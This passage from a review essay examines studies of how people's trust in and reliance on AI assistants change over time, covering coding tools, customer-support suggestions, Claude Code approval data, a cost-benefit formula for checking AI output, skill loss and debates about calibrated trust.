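The students also rated their agreement with six statements from 1 to 5. Shah and colleagues conclude that trust rose on average, but agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" only rose from 2.96 to 3.08 and then 3.15, and neither increase was statistically significant. The students' sense that they knew what Copilot would do next rose the most, from 2.59 to 3.83, but their willingness to believe its output without knowing that it was correct hardly changed, from 2.42 to 2.55.

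Among students whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code as a reason, while 54% of those whose trust fell mentioned incorrect code. Both groups may have been right if Copilot worked well for some students and badly for others. Shah and colleagues did not measure how accurate it was for each student, so they can't distinguish students who had discovered its limits from those who had overreacted to a single bad session.

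The lecture and the project differed in format and difficulty as well as length. In the lecture, an instructor demonstrated Copilot's features and pointed out some of its mistakes. The project was a much harder task that students did alone, so trust might have fallen just as often if they had started it on the first day.

After the project, 36.6% of all students said that Copilot needs a competent programmer. One had given it the entire program and repeatedly asked which file to change, but eventually had to find the file without its help. A single trust rating can't capture this kind of knowledge about where Copilot fails.

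### Six months of surveys and five days of advice

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months for *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*. The share who used AI every day rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Their average rating of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 5.0 on an eight-point scale, then stayed about the same, at 4.9. But their rating of how safely AI systems handle data fell from 5.9 to 4.9.

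However, some people dropped out between the three surveys and others joined, so the first had 21 participants, the second 36 and the third 23. If six of the first 21 had rated AI's reliability at 2 and then left, the average would have risen to 4.9 among the other 15 without anyone changing their mind.

Hümmer and colleagues measured the accuracy of participants' answers to four mathematical problems, not the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. On the hardest problem, 47.8% of the participants' answers were right, and their confidence in their solutions was 34.6 percentage points higher. This gap may not show excessive trust in ChatGPT, because participants could solve the problems without it, and the survey asked about confidence only if they had used it. The confidence figure may therefore come from a smaller group than the accuracy figure.

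Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, avoided the problem of changing samples by analysing the same 992 people, who talked to a language model about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person to a model that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a profile of the person from a questionnaire, or one with no personal information.

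In all three groups, people rated the model as more competent with each session, by about 0.14 points a day. They also said they were more likely to act on its advice. Personalisation did not make perceived competence grow faster. In the first session, people with either personalised model were less willing to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. By the fifth session, the group with questionnaire profiles had closed about half of that gap.

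Everyone in the analysis completed all five sessions, so the rise can't be due to different people taking part in later sessions. But the rise may have been smaller among everyone who started, because the roughly 10% who dropped out may have been less impressed.

This is good evidence that perceived competence can grow over a few days of use. But the argument that one-shot studies understate over-reliance depends on trust growing regardless of the AI's accuracy, which this evidence does not establish. Akbulut and colleagues did not vary the quality of the advice, and relationship advice is hard to mark as right or wrong. People may have rated the model more highly because it had helped them. No group answered the questions without also having the conversations, so some of the rise could have come from answering the same questions five days in a row.

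The researchers tested over-reliance once, after the last session. They had the AI suggest unusual uses for a household object and counted how many impossible suggestions people accepted. People with personalised models did not accept measurably more than the others. Because the researchers did not run the same test on the first day, we can't tell whether five days of use had made anyone less careful.

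### Years with a planning tool

Interviews can cover much longer periods. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (Kahr et al., 2025) reports interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. The experts came to trust the system despite knowing it had faults, but its frequently inconsistent behavior and the difficulty of seeing how it reached its plans limited their trust.

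The experts also overrode technically correct plans when they thought the plans would harm people's well-being. Suppose the system finds the shortest set of routes, but one driver would finish late for the third night running. A planner who swaps two routes to prevent this has rejected the right answer if only distance counts, and her decision would be classed as under-reliance in the four-outcome table. Yet she may have complete confidence in the system's calculations, because she is pursuing a goal that the system doesn't take into account.

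Experienced staff may therefore accept an AI's plans less often without trusting it less. Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, likewise concludes from its laboratory and field studies that trust and reliance are related but develop differently over time.

The interviews depend on people's memories of how their views changed, and people who disliked the system may have left the job. Without a record of how good the system's plans were each year, nobody can check whether the experts' trust changed as the plans got better or worse.

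### Support staff who followed more suggestions each month

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) recorded how workers used AI advice over months and how well they did their jobs. They analysed 3 million chats between customers and 5,172 support workers for a large American software company. Of these workers, 1,636 received an AI assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant, an early system built on GPT-3, suggested replies that the workers could send, edit or ignore.

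Adherence, the share of suggestions that a worker copied or retyped almost unchanged, averaged 38%. The third of workers with the lowest adherence in their first month, less than 20%, had increased it by more than half by the fifth month. The third with the highest adherence stayed just above 50%. Workers with more than a year in the job were more sceptical at first, following 30% of suggestions compared with 37% for those with less than three months, but that difference had disappeared after five months.

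Some of the rise in the lowest third could be a statistical artefact, since people with an unusually low first month often have a more typical second one. But the same effect should have lowered adherence in the highest third, where it held steady. The rise also appeared when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each worker only with herself, so it didn't come solely from sceptics quitting.

The study can't measure calibration directly because nobody marked the individual suggestions as right or wrong. But access to the assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15% on average. The gain was close to 25% for the fifth of workers who followed the most suggestions in their first month and about 10% for the fifth who followed the fewest. So relying on the assistant more over time may well have been sensible for most workers.

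The most skilled workers' adherence rose as fast as everyone else's, although the assistant did not measurably increase the number of problems they solved per hour. The share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some of them were relying on the assistant too much, because accepting an adequate reply takes less effort than writing a better one. As in the model by Holstein and colleagues, that can be a rational choice that more experience with the AI would not change.

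The evidence for over-reliance is indirect, because the slight fall in quality is an average across all the chats the best workers handled while they had access to the assistant. The researchers would need to show that the fall came from chats in which a worker accepted a poor suggestion.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used technical failures that cut off the suggestions to see how people worked without them. During these outages, workers still finished chats 15–25% faster than before they had the assistant. When an outage came after one month of use, workers were not much faster than before, but when it came after three months, they were. The gain appeared among workers who had followed many suggestions from the start, not among those who had often ignored them. This suggests that workers learned from following the AI's advice, and it counts against the fear that they had lost the ability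 to work unaided.

The failures were rare, so these estimates are imprecise. Chats also shortened by only 10–15% when the assistant was working, less than they did during the failures. It would be strange if people worked faster without its help than with it, so the chats during failures may have been easier. The researchers could measure only how long those chats lasted, not whether the workers solved the customers' problems.

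*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a newer field study of customer service at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, found that the lowest-performing fifth of workers followed the AI's suggestions 39.3% of the time and the highest-performing fifth 18.3%. At the American company, adherence was similar at all levels of skill. The Alibaba result is what one would expect if people compare the AI's ability with their own. But one average per group can't show whether the best workers became more selective over time or ignored most suggestions from the first day.

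### Do people get better results with experience?

Companies that run AI services can observe far more people than any of these studies did. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, compared newer and older accounts in its March Economic Index report, *Learning curves*, using conversations from one week in February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after also adjusting for the model, the type of use and the country.

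One explanation is that people learn to use Claude better, perhaps by writing clearer requests or learning which tasks to give it. But Anthropic compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone from their first month to their seventh. Its measure of experience is also rough, because someone who signed up in July and didn't return until February would count as experienced.

Success was also hard to measure. A Claude model read each conversation and judged whether it had succeeded, without knowing whether the user's code later failed or their letter got a reply. A conversation can look successful if the user accepts a wrong answer and thanks the chatbot.

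This could make complacency look like skill. Suppose 30% of conversations fail, for new and experienced users alike, and the grading model counts a failure only when the user objects. If new users object to half of the failures, the model will record a success rate of 85%. If experienced users check less and object to only a third, it will record 90%. Experienced users would appear to do 5 points better only because they notice fewer mistakes. There is no evidence that this happened, but the recorded gap can't rule it out.

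Early adopters may also have been better at using Claude from the start. Comparing people within the same task controls for the possibility that experienced users bring easier work, but not for differences in how well people know a subject or how clearly they describe a problem.

A similar gap could arise because some users leave. Suppose 1,000 people sign up in August. Half have work that suits Claude and succeed 80% of the time, and half have work that doesn't and succeed 60% of the time, so the average is 70%. By February, 420 of the first group and 180 of the second remain. Their average is 74%, although nobody has improved. If a similar mix of 1,000 people signs up in February, the remaining August users will average 4 points higher than the new ones.

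Anthropic acknowledges that both effects could contribute, and expects to be able to separate them from learning over time. One test would be to compare the first month of the people who stayed with that of other beginners. If the people who stayed were already 4 points more successful, learning is not needed to explain the gap. Learning becomes a much better explanation if they started at the same level and then improved more, provided the comparison also allows for improvements in the models they used.

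Even a clear learning effect would not show that people's trust had become better calibrated, because a person can write better requests, get better answers and still expect too much from them.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

How much people supervise an AI is a more direct sign of reliance. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands for the user. At the time of the company's first study, it required the user's approval before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions.

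In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (the work Claude does after each user message) among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop Claude halfway, while experienced users let it work and intervene when something goes wrong. If that is right, experienced users may be checking less often but at better moments.

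The same figures could describe people who check less overall. Anthropic later reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission requests. If a turn involves four requests and a user has a 3% chance of refusing each, she will refuse at least one in about 11% of turns. Once she approves everything automatically, those refusals disappear, and interrupting in an extra 4% of turns would not make up for them.

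The two averages also don't show whether people interrupt in the sessions they approve automatically. Suppose experienced users approve 40% of their sessions automatically and never interrupt those, but interrupt 15% of turns in the rest. If all sessions have the same number of turns, they interrupt 9% of turns overall, although nobody is supervising the automatic sessions.

Harder tasks are another possible explanation. Anthropic found that people interrupt more when the task is more complex, and notes that experienced users may take on more challenging work. A user's interruptions could then rise even if her way of supervising had not changed.

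Some of the rise in automatic approval may have little to do with trust in the AI. Manual approval was the default, and some new users may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken time to find the setting. The most experienced users were also unusual. The data on automatic approval covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study had averaged about five a day, and people who disliked Claude Code would rarely have used it that much.

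The reasons for interrupting leave this question open, because users often interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. When a Claude model sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

To find out whether supervision improves, researchers would need to know which turns were going wrong. Suppose one turn in five goes wrong. A user who interrupts 9% of the good turns and 9% of the bad ones has learned nothing about when to step in. Another user who interrupts 33% of the bad turns and 3% of the good ones also interrupts 9% overall, but she tells the two apart well.

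Anthropic's data on its own staff come closer to testing calibration, because they include a measure of success. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Calibrated users would rely more on a system that has improved. But a Claude model again judged success, and the staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct, while watching just as closely.

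According to Anthropic's August announcement, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to perform a single action. This fits the idea that people save their attention for decisions that matter more. Users may also reject a sound plan because they want something else, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch errors.

From 14 August 2026, Anthropic set the default on most individual and team plans to a form of automatic approval in which a second program screens each action. Later figures for automatic approval will therefore be weak evidence of what users chose or how far they trusted the AI.

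### Experience with the tool or knowledge of the subject

People may supervise an AI well because they know the subject, regardless of how long they have used it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A Claude model rated how expert each user seemed at the task. An accountant who had never written code could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce, and an experienced engineer could count as a novice in an unfamiliar programming language.

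The study's strictest measure of success required firm evidence in the record, such as code passing its tests or the user confirming that the result was right.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| **Success with firm evidence** | 15% | 28–33% |
| **At least partial success** | 77% | 91–92% |
| **Gave up after the session ran into trouble** | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures are adjusted for the type and value of the task, its subject, the month, and whether the user worked in software. Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to get most of the benefit.

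Experts also delegated more. Each of their messages led Claude to take about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Giving an AI more to do at a time can therefore accompany better results. Judged only by actions per message, the experts would seem less careful than the novices, but they may have given Claude clearer instructions.

The ratings of expertise and success are not fully independent, because models derived both from the same conversations. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. If a session goes badly because the user misunderstands the problem, the bad session may also lower her expertise rating, which would make expertise look more useful than it is.

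The sessions came from about 235,000 people, fewer than two each on average, so the study mostly compares different users and can't show whether anyone improves with practice. It does give a reason to doubt that time with an AI is enough to teach people when to trust it. Someone who has used Claude Code for 750 sessions may know its habits very well, but she may be no better than a beginner at spotting a wrong answer in a language she doesn't know.

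## When people check less: justified trust, complacency and lost skill

A person who can't recognise a wrong answer gains little by looking for one. Whether to check an AI's output therefore depends on the user's own skill, as well as on how often the AI is wrong, what a mistake would cost and how much effort a check takes. Checking pays when:

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the AI is right, *d* is the chance that a check catches an existing error, *L* is the loss from an uncaught error, and *c* is the cost of a check. The left side is the average loss that a check prevents.

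Suppose an error costs £100 and a check takes £5 worth of the user's time.

| | Loss prevented per check | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right 90% of the time, check catches 80% of errors** | £8.00 | Yes |
| **AI right 98% of the time, check catches 80% of errors** | £1.60 | No |
| **AI right 90% of the time, check catches 40% of errors** | £4.00 | No |

With the 98% accurate AI, the user should accept every answer unchecked, because catching the errors would take more effort than it saved. A researcher who looked only at the wrong answers, two in every hundred, would still record an over-reliance rate of 100%, because the user accepts all of them.

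The AI makes errors as often in the last row as in the first, but the user now catches only 40% of them instead of 80%. Before, each answer cost her £7 on average: £5 for the check and £2 for the errors she missed. Now an answer would cost her £11 if she checked it and £10 if she didn't, so she is right to stop checking. But she is £3 worse off per answer than before, and she accepts ten wrong answers in every hundred instead of two.

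Rearranging the formula shows that checking is worthwhile only when the AI's accuracy is below 1 − *c*/(*dL*), which is 93.75% for the skilled user and 87.5% for the less skilled one. If the AI's accuracy is between those figures, only the skilled user should check its answers.

### Complacency

By this formula, a user is complacent if she skips checks that would prevent enough loss to justify the effort, given the AI's actual accuracy. One user might skip checks because she thinks a 90% accurate AI is 98% accurate, perhaps having missed many of its errors. Another might know the true figure but let her attention wander. Better information about the AI's accuracy would help only the first user.

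A user can be complacent about an AI's harder answers even when its overall accuracy is high. Suppose an AI is right on all 80 routine answers and 18 of 20 harder ones, so it is 98% accurate overall. Checking all 100 answers would cost £500 and prevent £160 of losses. Checking only the 20 harder ones would cost £100 and prevent the same £160. A user who never checks does better than one who always checks, but she is complacent about the harder answers because checking them would save more than it costs.

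Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. One likely reason practice doesn't help is that most checks of a reliable system find nothing wrong. Someone who inspects 50 outputs from a 98% accurate AI will encounter only about one error.

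Missing an error does not prove complacency, though. A user who checks everything and catches 80% of errors still misses one in five. Competing tasks also raise the cost of a check, because checking takes time from other work. If that raised the cost from £5 to £9, the skilled user should stop checking even the 90% accurate AI. To call a user complacent, researchers need to know how often she checked and what each check cost her, as well as what she missed. They need the same information to call experienced Claude Code users complacent for approving more actions automatically.

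### Solving problems after the AI has gone

If using an AI weakens people's skills, a habit of not checking the AI's work could become justified because it has gone on long enough. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested part of this idea in three randomised trials with 1,222 people.

In the first trial, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The other group had no help. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The second trial repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

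| Problems solved alone at the end | After AI help | Never had AI help |
|---|---|---|
| **Trial 1: fractions, solved** | 57% | 74% |
| **Trial 1: fractions, skipped** | 20% | 11% |
| **Trial 2: fractions, solved** | 71% | 77% |
| **Trial 2: fractions, skipped** | 10% | 7% |
| **Trial 3: reading, solved** | 76% | 89% |
| **Trial 3: reading, skipped** | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first trial is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying from the AI. This rule and an attention check removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 in the other group. In the second trial, the researchers instead screened people with a short test before the AI appeared, and each group lost about 12%. The 6-point gap in that trial is the better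 estimate for fractions. The difference in skipping in the second trial could have been due to chance.

In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for the group that never had the AI. These results don't establish that hints are harmless, because people chose for themselves how to use the AI. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%. They had received no more help than the group without access, so they were probably different to begin with, although the groups' scores on the opening test did not differ significantly.

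These trials show that a short period of AI help can leave people worse at solving problems alone than people who spent the same time practising. Some of that gap may come from the other group's extra practice, so the trials don't show that anyone lost a skill they already had. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, and note that the effect might fade within hours or build up over months. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, support workers worked faster during outages after months with an assistant, which suggests that some kinds of help can teach.

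The trials also did not measure whether people could catch an AI's errors. The AI had the correct solutions, so there was almost nothing to catch. People can often check an answer without solving the problem themselves. A person who can't add 5/6 and 1/3 may still see that the sum must be more than 1.

As a rough guide, suppose people can check the AI's answer only by solving the problem again, so that *d*, the share of errors a check catches, equals the share of problems they solve. If the AI is 90% accurate and each error costs £100, the fall from 77% to 71% in the second trial would reduce the loss prevented per check from £7.70 to £7.10. The larger fall in the first trial would reduce it from £7.40 to £5.70. More errors would get through, but a check that costs £5 would still be worth making.

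The greater willingness to give up may matter more. Liu and colleagues suggest that after an AI has answered in seconds, people come to expect tasks to be quick, and working alone feels harder. This would raise *c* in the formula. Someone who could still catch 80% of errors would stop checking if a check felt like £9 worth of effort instead of £5.

### Students who think less and chess players who study their wins

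Surveys cover longer periods of use than these trials, but they cannot easily separate cause from effect. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted generative AI more also used it more routinely, and those who used it more reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less need to understand their coursework. The link with reflection was the strongest. Students whose use was one standard deviation higher reported about 0.66 standard deviations less reflection.

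Choudhuri and colleagues describe a possible "cognitive debt cycle", in which students hand over mental work, become less able to do it, and then need the AI more. Their data fit that account, but they also fit the reverse, since students who already dislike puzzling over their coursework have more reason to use an AI. Choudhuri and colleagues assume in their statistical model that trust leads to use and that use reduces thinking, but data from a single point in time can't test the direction. They say themselves that they report associations. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) likewise warns that surveys of this kind do not establish a decline in skill.

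More experienced and more senior students showed the same pattern as the others. This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's view that practice alone does not overcome complacency. However, the survey measured general study habits, not whether students noticed an AI's mistakes.

Students can also check AI output diligently but get only part of the benefit because they lack the skill to judge it well. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of students endorsed verifying AI output, but they reported less growth in their ability to evaluate its accuracy. One student who looked up sources and data said, "my judgment is not yet that strong".

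Records of behaviour avoid the problems of self-report. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) followed more than 52,000 people on the chess website Lichess through their games against computer opponents. After each game, a player could have a chess program far stronger than any human grade every move and show the best alternatives.

People asked for this analysis after 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses. Stronger players were more willing to look at their losses. Once Riedl and Bogert adjusted for the fact that motivated players seek more feedback, they found no effect of analysing either wins or losses on the accuracy of later moves. They conclude that motivated players would have improved just as much without the AI. Before the adjustment, each extra loss analysed went with a rise of 0.05 points in accuracy, on a scale where the average was 88, and each extra win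 went with a fall of the same size.

That adjustment relies on debatable assumptions. To separate the effect of feedback from the effect of motivation, Riedl and Bogert used two variables that should change how much feedback players get but not how hard they try: how many games other players had analysed that day, and whether the player had ever used the feature before. But keen players may well discover the feature sooner, so the null result is weaker evidence than one from a randomised trial would be.

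The chess program graded finished games, so these players weren't relying on it during play. The study is therefore better evidence about how people regain or build skill than about how they lose it. Free access to an expert AI that explains every mistake did not measurably improve the average player, and people mostly asked it about the games where they had least to learn. A company can't count on its staff to study an AI's reasoning, so showing it to them may not preserve their skills.

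### The value of skill that nobody is using

The formula takes a user's skill as given, so letting that skill decline never counts as a mistake. But checking now may also preserve her ability to check later, a benefit the formula leaves out.

Suppose she handles 1,000 answers from the 98% accurate AI, then an update makes it 90% accurate for the next 1,000. If she can still catch 80% of errors and knows about the change, those later answers cost her £7 each. If she can now catch only 40%, they cost £10 each, so her skill is worth £3,000. Checking one in ten of the first 1,000 answers would have lost her £3.40 a time, or £340 in all. If that were enough to keep her in practice, she would have lost £340 to save £3,000. No study described here shows how much practice is enough.

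### Assistance that learns when to help

An alternative is for the AI to help in ways that keep people thinking. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that learns which kind of help to give each person on each decision. Participants chose which of two sets of exercises would better suit an imaginary person with particular goals, preferences and health problems. The system could do four things:

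- give no help
- give a relevant fact without a recommendation
- give a recommendation with an explanation
- offer a recommendation that appeared only if the person clicked for it

The researchers first collected data from 142 people who received these kinds of help more or less at random. They sorted every decision into one of 64 situations. Each situation combined the concept at issue, such as safety or intensity, with two measures of what the person knew, whether the AI was right, and the person's "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. The system then estimated the value of each kind of help in each situation, passing through the data repeatedly and applying a standard rule called Q-learning:

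new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + *γ* × best value in the next situation − old value)

The reward was a weighted mix of two results:

reward = (1 − *λ*) × right answer now + *λ* × right answer later, without help

To optimise accuracy, the researchers set *λ* and *γ* to 0, so that only the current answer counted. To optimise learning, they set *λ* to 1 and *γ* to 0.99, so that only later, unaided answers counted and future questions mattered almost as much as the present one. In use, the system chose the kind of help with the highest value.

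Buçinca and colleagues tested the result on 316 people and then on another 964. In both experiments, people decided more accurately with the accuracy version than with the standard arrangement, which always gave a recommendation and an explanation. Some groups were also more accurate than the AI. In the first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking were right 75% of the time with the accuracy version, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people alone.

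The accuracy version had an advantage that no real assistant has, because the researchers gave it data on when the AI was wrong. In those cases it often withheld the AI's advice. In the first experiment the AI was right on 15 of 21 questions, or 71%. If people had followed it on those 15 and answered the other six alone with 59% accuracy, they would have scored 88%, so the 75% they achieved is less impressive than it looks next to the AI's own score. A summary of the journal version by Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes the system as taking account of the AI's confidence. An assistant with only a confidence score would sometimes withhold good advice and show bad advice.

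Learning was much harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from the learning version than from the accuracy version, but not measurably more than from the standard arrangement. In the second experiment, no version differed significantly from any other in the main comparison. The system may have had too little data, since 24 decisions from each of 142 people, spread over 64 situations and four kinds of help, average about 13 per combination. Buçinca and colleagues also point out that people could learn facts about exercise from the explanations, but not how to weigh one goal against another, which the task required.

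In a separate comparison, people with a low need for cognition learned more when they always received a fact without a recommendation than when they received both, but they also made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. The AI's facts were still true in those cases, but they supported the worse choice. For example, it praised running as intense exercise to someone who wanted to become more flexible. People who thought about such a fact could learn from it and still be misled. People may therefore need different kinds of help to learn about a subject and to avoid bad advice.

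All of this happened within single sessions. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) warns that prompts to stop and think may lose their effect as people learn to click through them, as they do with familiar security warnings. A professional who reflects only when the software tells her to may also lose the habit of reflecting unprompted. An employer who counts completed cases has little reason to pay for a tool whose prompts slow staff down when a rival product does not.

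### Checking as a routine

If people's trust is often wrong and their attention unreliable, it might be better to make checking a routine that doesn't depend on trust. Pyae (2026) argues for this in *Verification Without Distrust*, based on a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users. About two-thirds agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, but only 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers. Trust and checking were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Some users said they trusted the chatbot and still always checked it. Pyae compares this to proofreading, which careful writers do without thinking badly of their own work.

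The survey asked one question about trust and one about checking, and it relied on self-reports, so it could have missed a modest relationship. After Pyae excluded five people who gave the same answer to every question, the correlation was −0.12. This is in the direction the usual view of trust predicts, but it could still be due to chance.

Trust can influence checking even when the two are uncorrelated, because the stakes also affect whether a check is worthwhile. Suppose one user believes a chatbot is right 98% of the time and asks it about a contract, where an error would cost £1,000. Another believes it is right 90% of the time and asks about a £50 purchase. If each would catch 80% of errors, a check prevents an expected loss of £16 for the first user and £4 for the second. If a check costs £5, the more trusting user should check and the less trusting one shouldn't. Both take the chatbot's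 accuracy into account, but a survey that ignored the stakes would not detect its influence.

The example also supports Pyae's main point, because the first user has good reason to check a chatbot she trusts. People seem to follow this logic to some extent, since 68% said they always verify facts, compared with 37% for creative ideas.

How much people trust AI may not predict how much they rely on it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI systems' competence but relied on them heavily, partly because an AI is available at two in the morning. Making these students more sceptical would change little, since they already doubt AI. A routine for checking its output might help more.

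A strict routine wastes effort on answers that are nearly always right, but checking a random sample also shows the user how accurate the AI is, a benefit the formula leaves out. If she checks 50 random answers and catches 80% of errors, she will find about four from a 90% accurate AI and fewer than one from a 98% accurate AI. If her skill declines and she catches only 40%, she will find about two and fewer than one, so the two systems become harder to tell apart. Lost skill therefore makes it harder to judge both individual answers and the AI's overall accuracy.

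### Is trust the wrong thing to aim for?

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) raises a more radical objection, that calibrated trust is often the wrong goal. It gives the example of a hiker at a fork in foggy mountains with a storm coming. An app correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the app about distance, but shelter and safe footing mattered more.

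Benk and Sokol use a distinction from decision theory between small and large worlds. In a small world, a person knows the options and what might follow from each, even if she doesn't know the odds. In a large world, she may not know all the options or even what she wants. They argue that calibrating trust makes sense only in small worlds, because it requires three things:

- somebody can say whether the AI's output was correct
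- that standard stays the same, although talking to an AI may change what the person wants
- the goals and options are already settled

Following an AI's advice is also only one way of dealing with uncertainty. The hiker could wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced. Benk and Sokol therefore want AI systems to help people work out what their goals and options are, and how to go about deciding, before anyone asks which option is best. They use "alignment" to mean people and AI resolving these uncertainties together, which they can't do if the assistant only gives an answer to accept or reject.

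The same criticism applies to the checking formula. It needs a probability that the AI is right and an estimate of how much harm an error would do, and the hiker had neither. The rational benchmark that Guo and colleagues use also assumes a well-defined problem, and Benk and Sokol say it works well only because of that assumption. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about essays, and instead classifies the ways students rely on AI to write them.

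Those who still want trust calibrated can reasonably reply that the hiker's trust in the app was accurate for distances, and that her mistake was to let it settle a question about safety. Lee and See's idea of functional specificity, which means matching trust to each thing a system can do, already covers this. Benk and Sokol could answer that she first had to think of shelter, and that knowing how accurate the app was would not have prompted her to.

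Open-ended work also contains many parts that are either right or wrong. For example, each reference in an essay either exists or doesn't. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends matching the effort of checking to each tool's record of errors on each kind of task, and verifying every reference that an AI generates. It argues that checking everything equally wastes time and teaches students nothing about where errors are likely. To divide limited time sensibly, people need some estimate of how often the AI is wrong at each task, and calibration is meant to improve that estimate.

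People still need to judge how much to trust an AI when it helps with goals and options. If the app had suggested waiting for the fog to clear, the hiker would still have needed some idea of how good its suggestions like that were.

Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, so the disagreement is narrower than their title suggests. The dispute is about how many real decisions are well defined, and whether researchers distort the others to make them measurable. They offer no experiment comparing their approach with calibration. Such an experiment would be hard to score because, as they admit, most people would call the hiker's choice a failure however carefully she made it.
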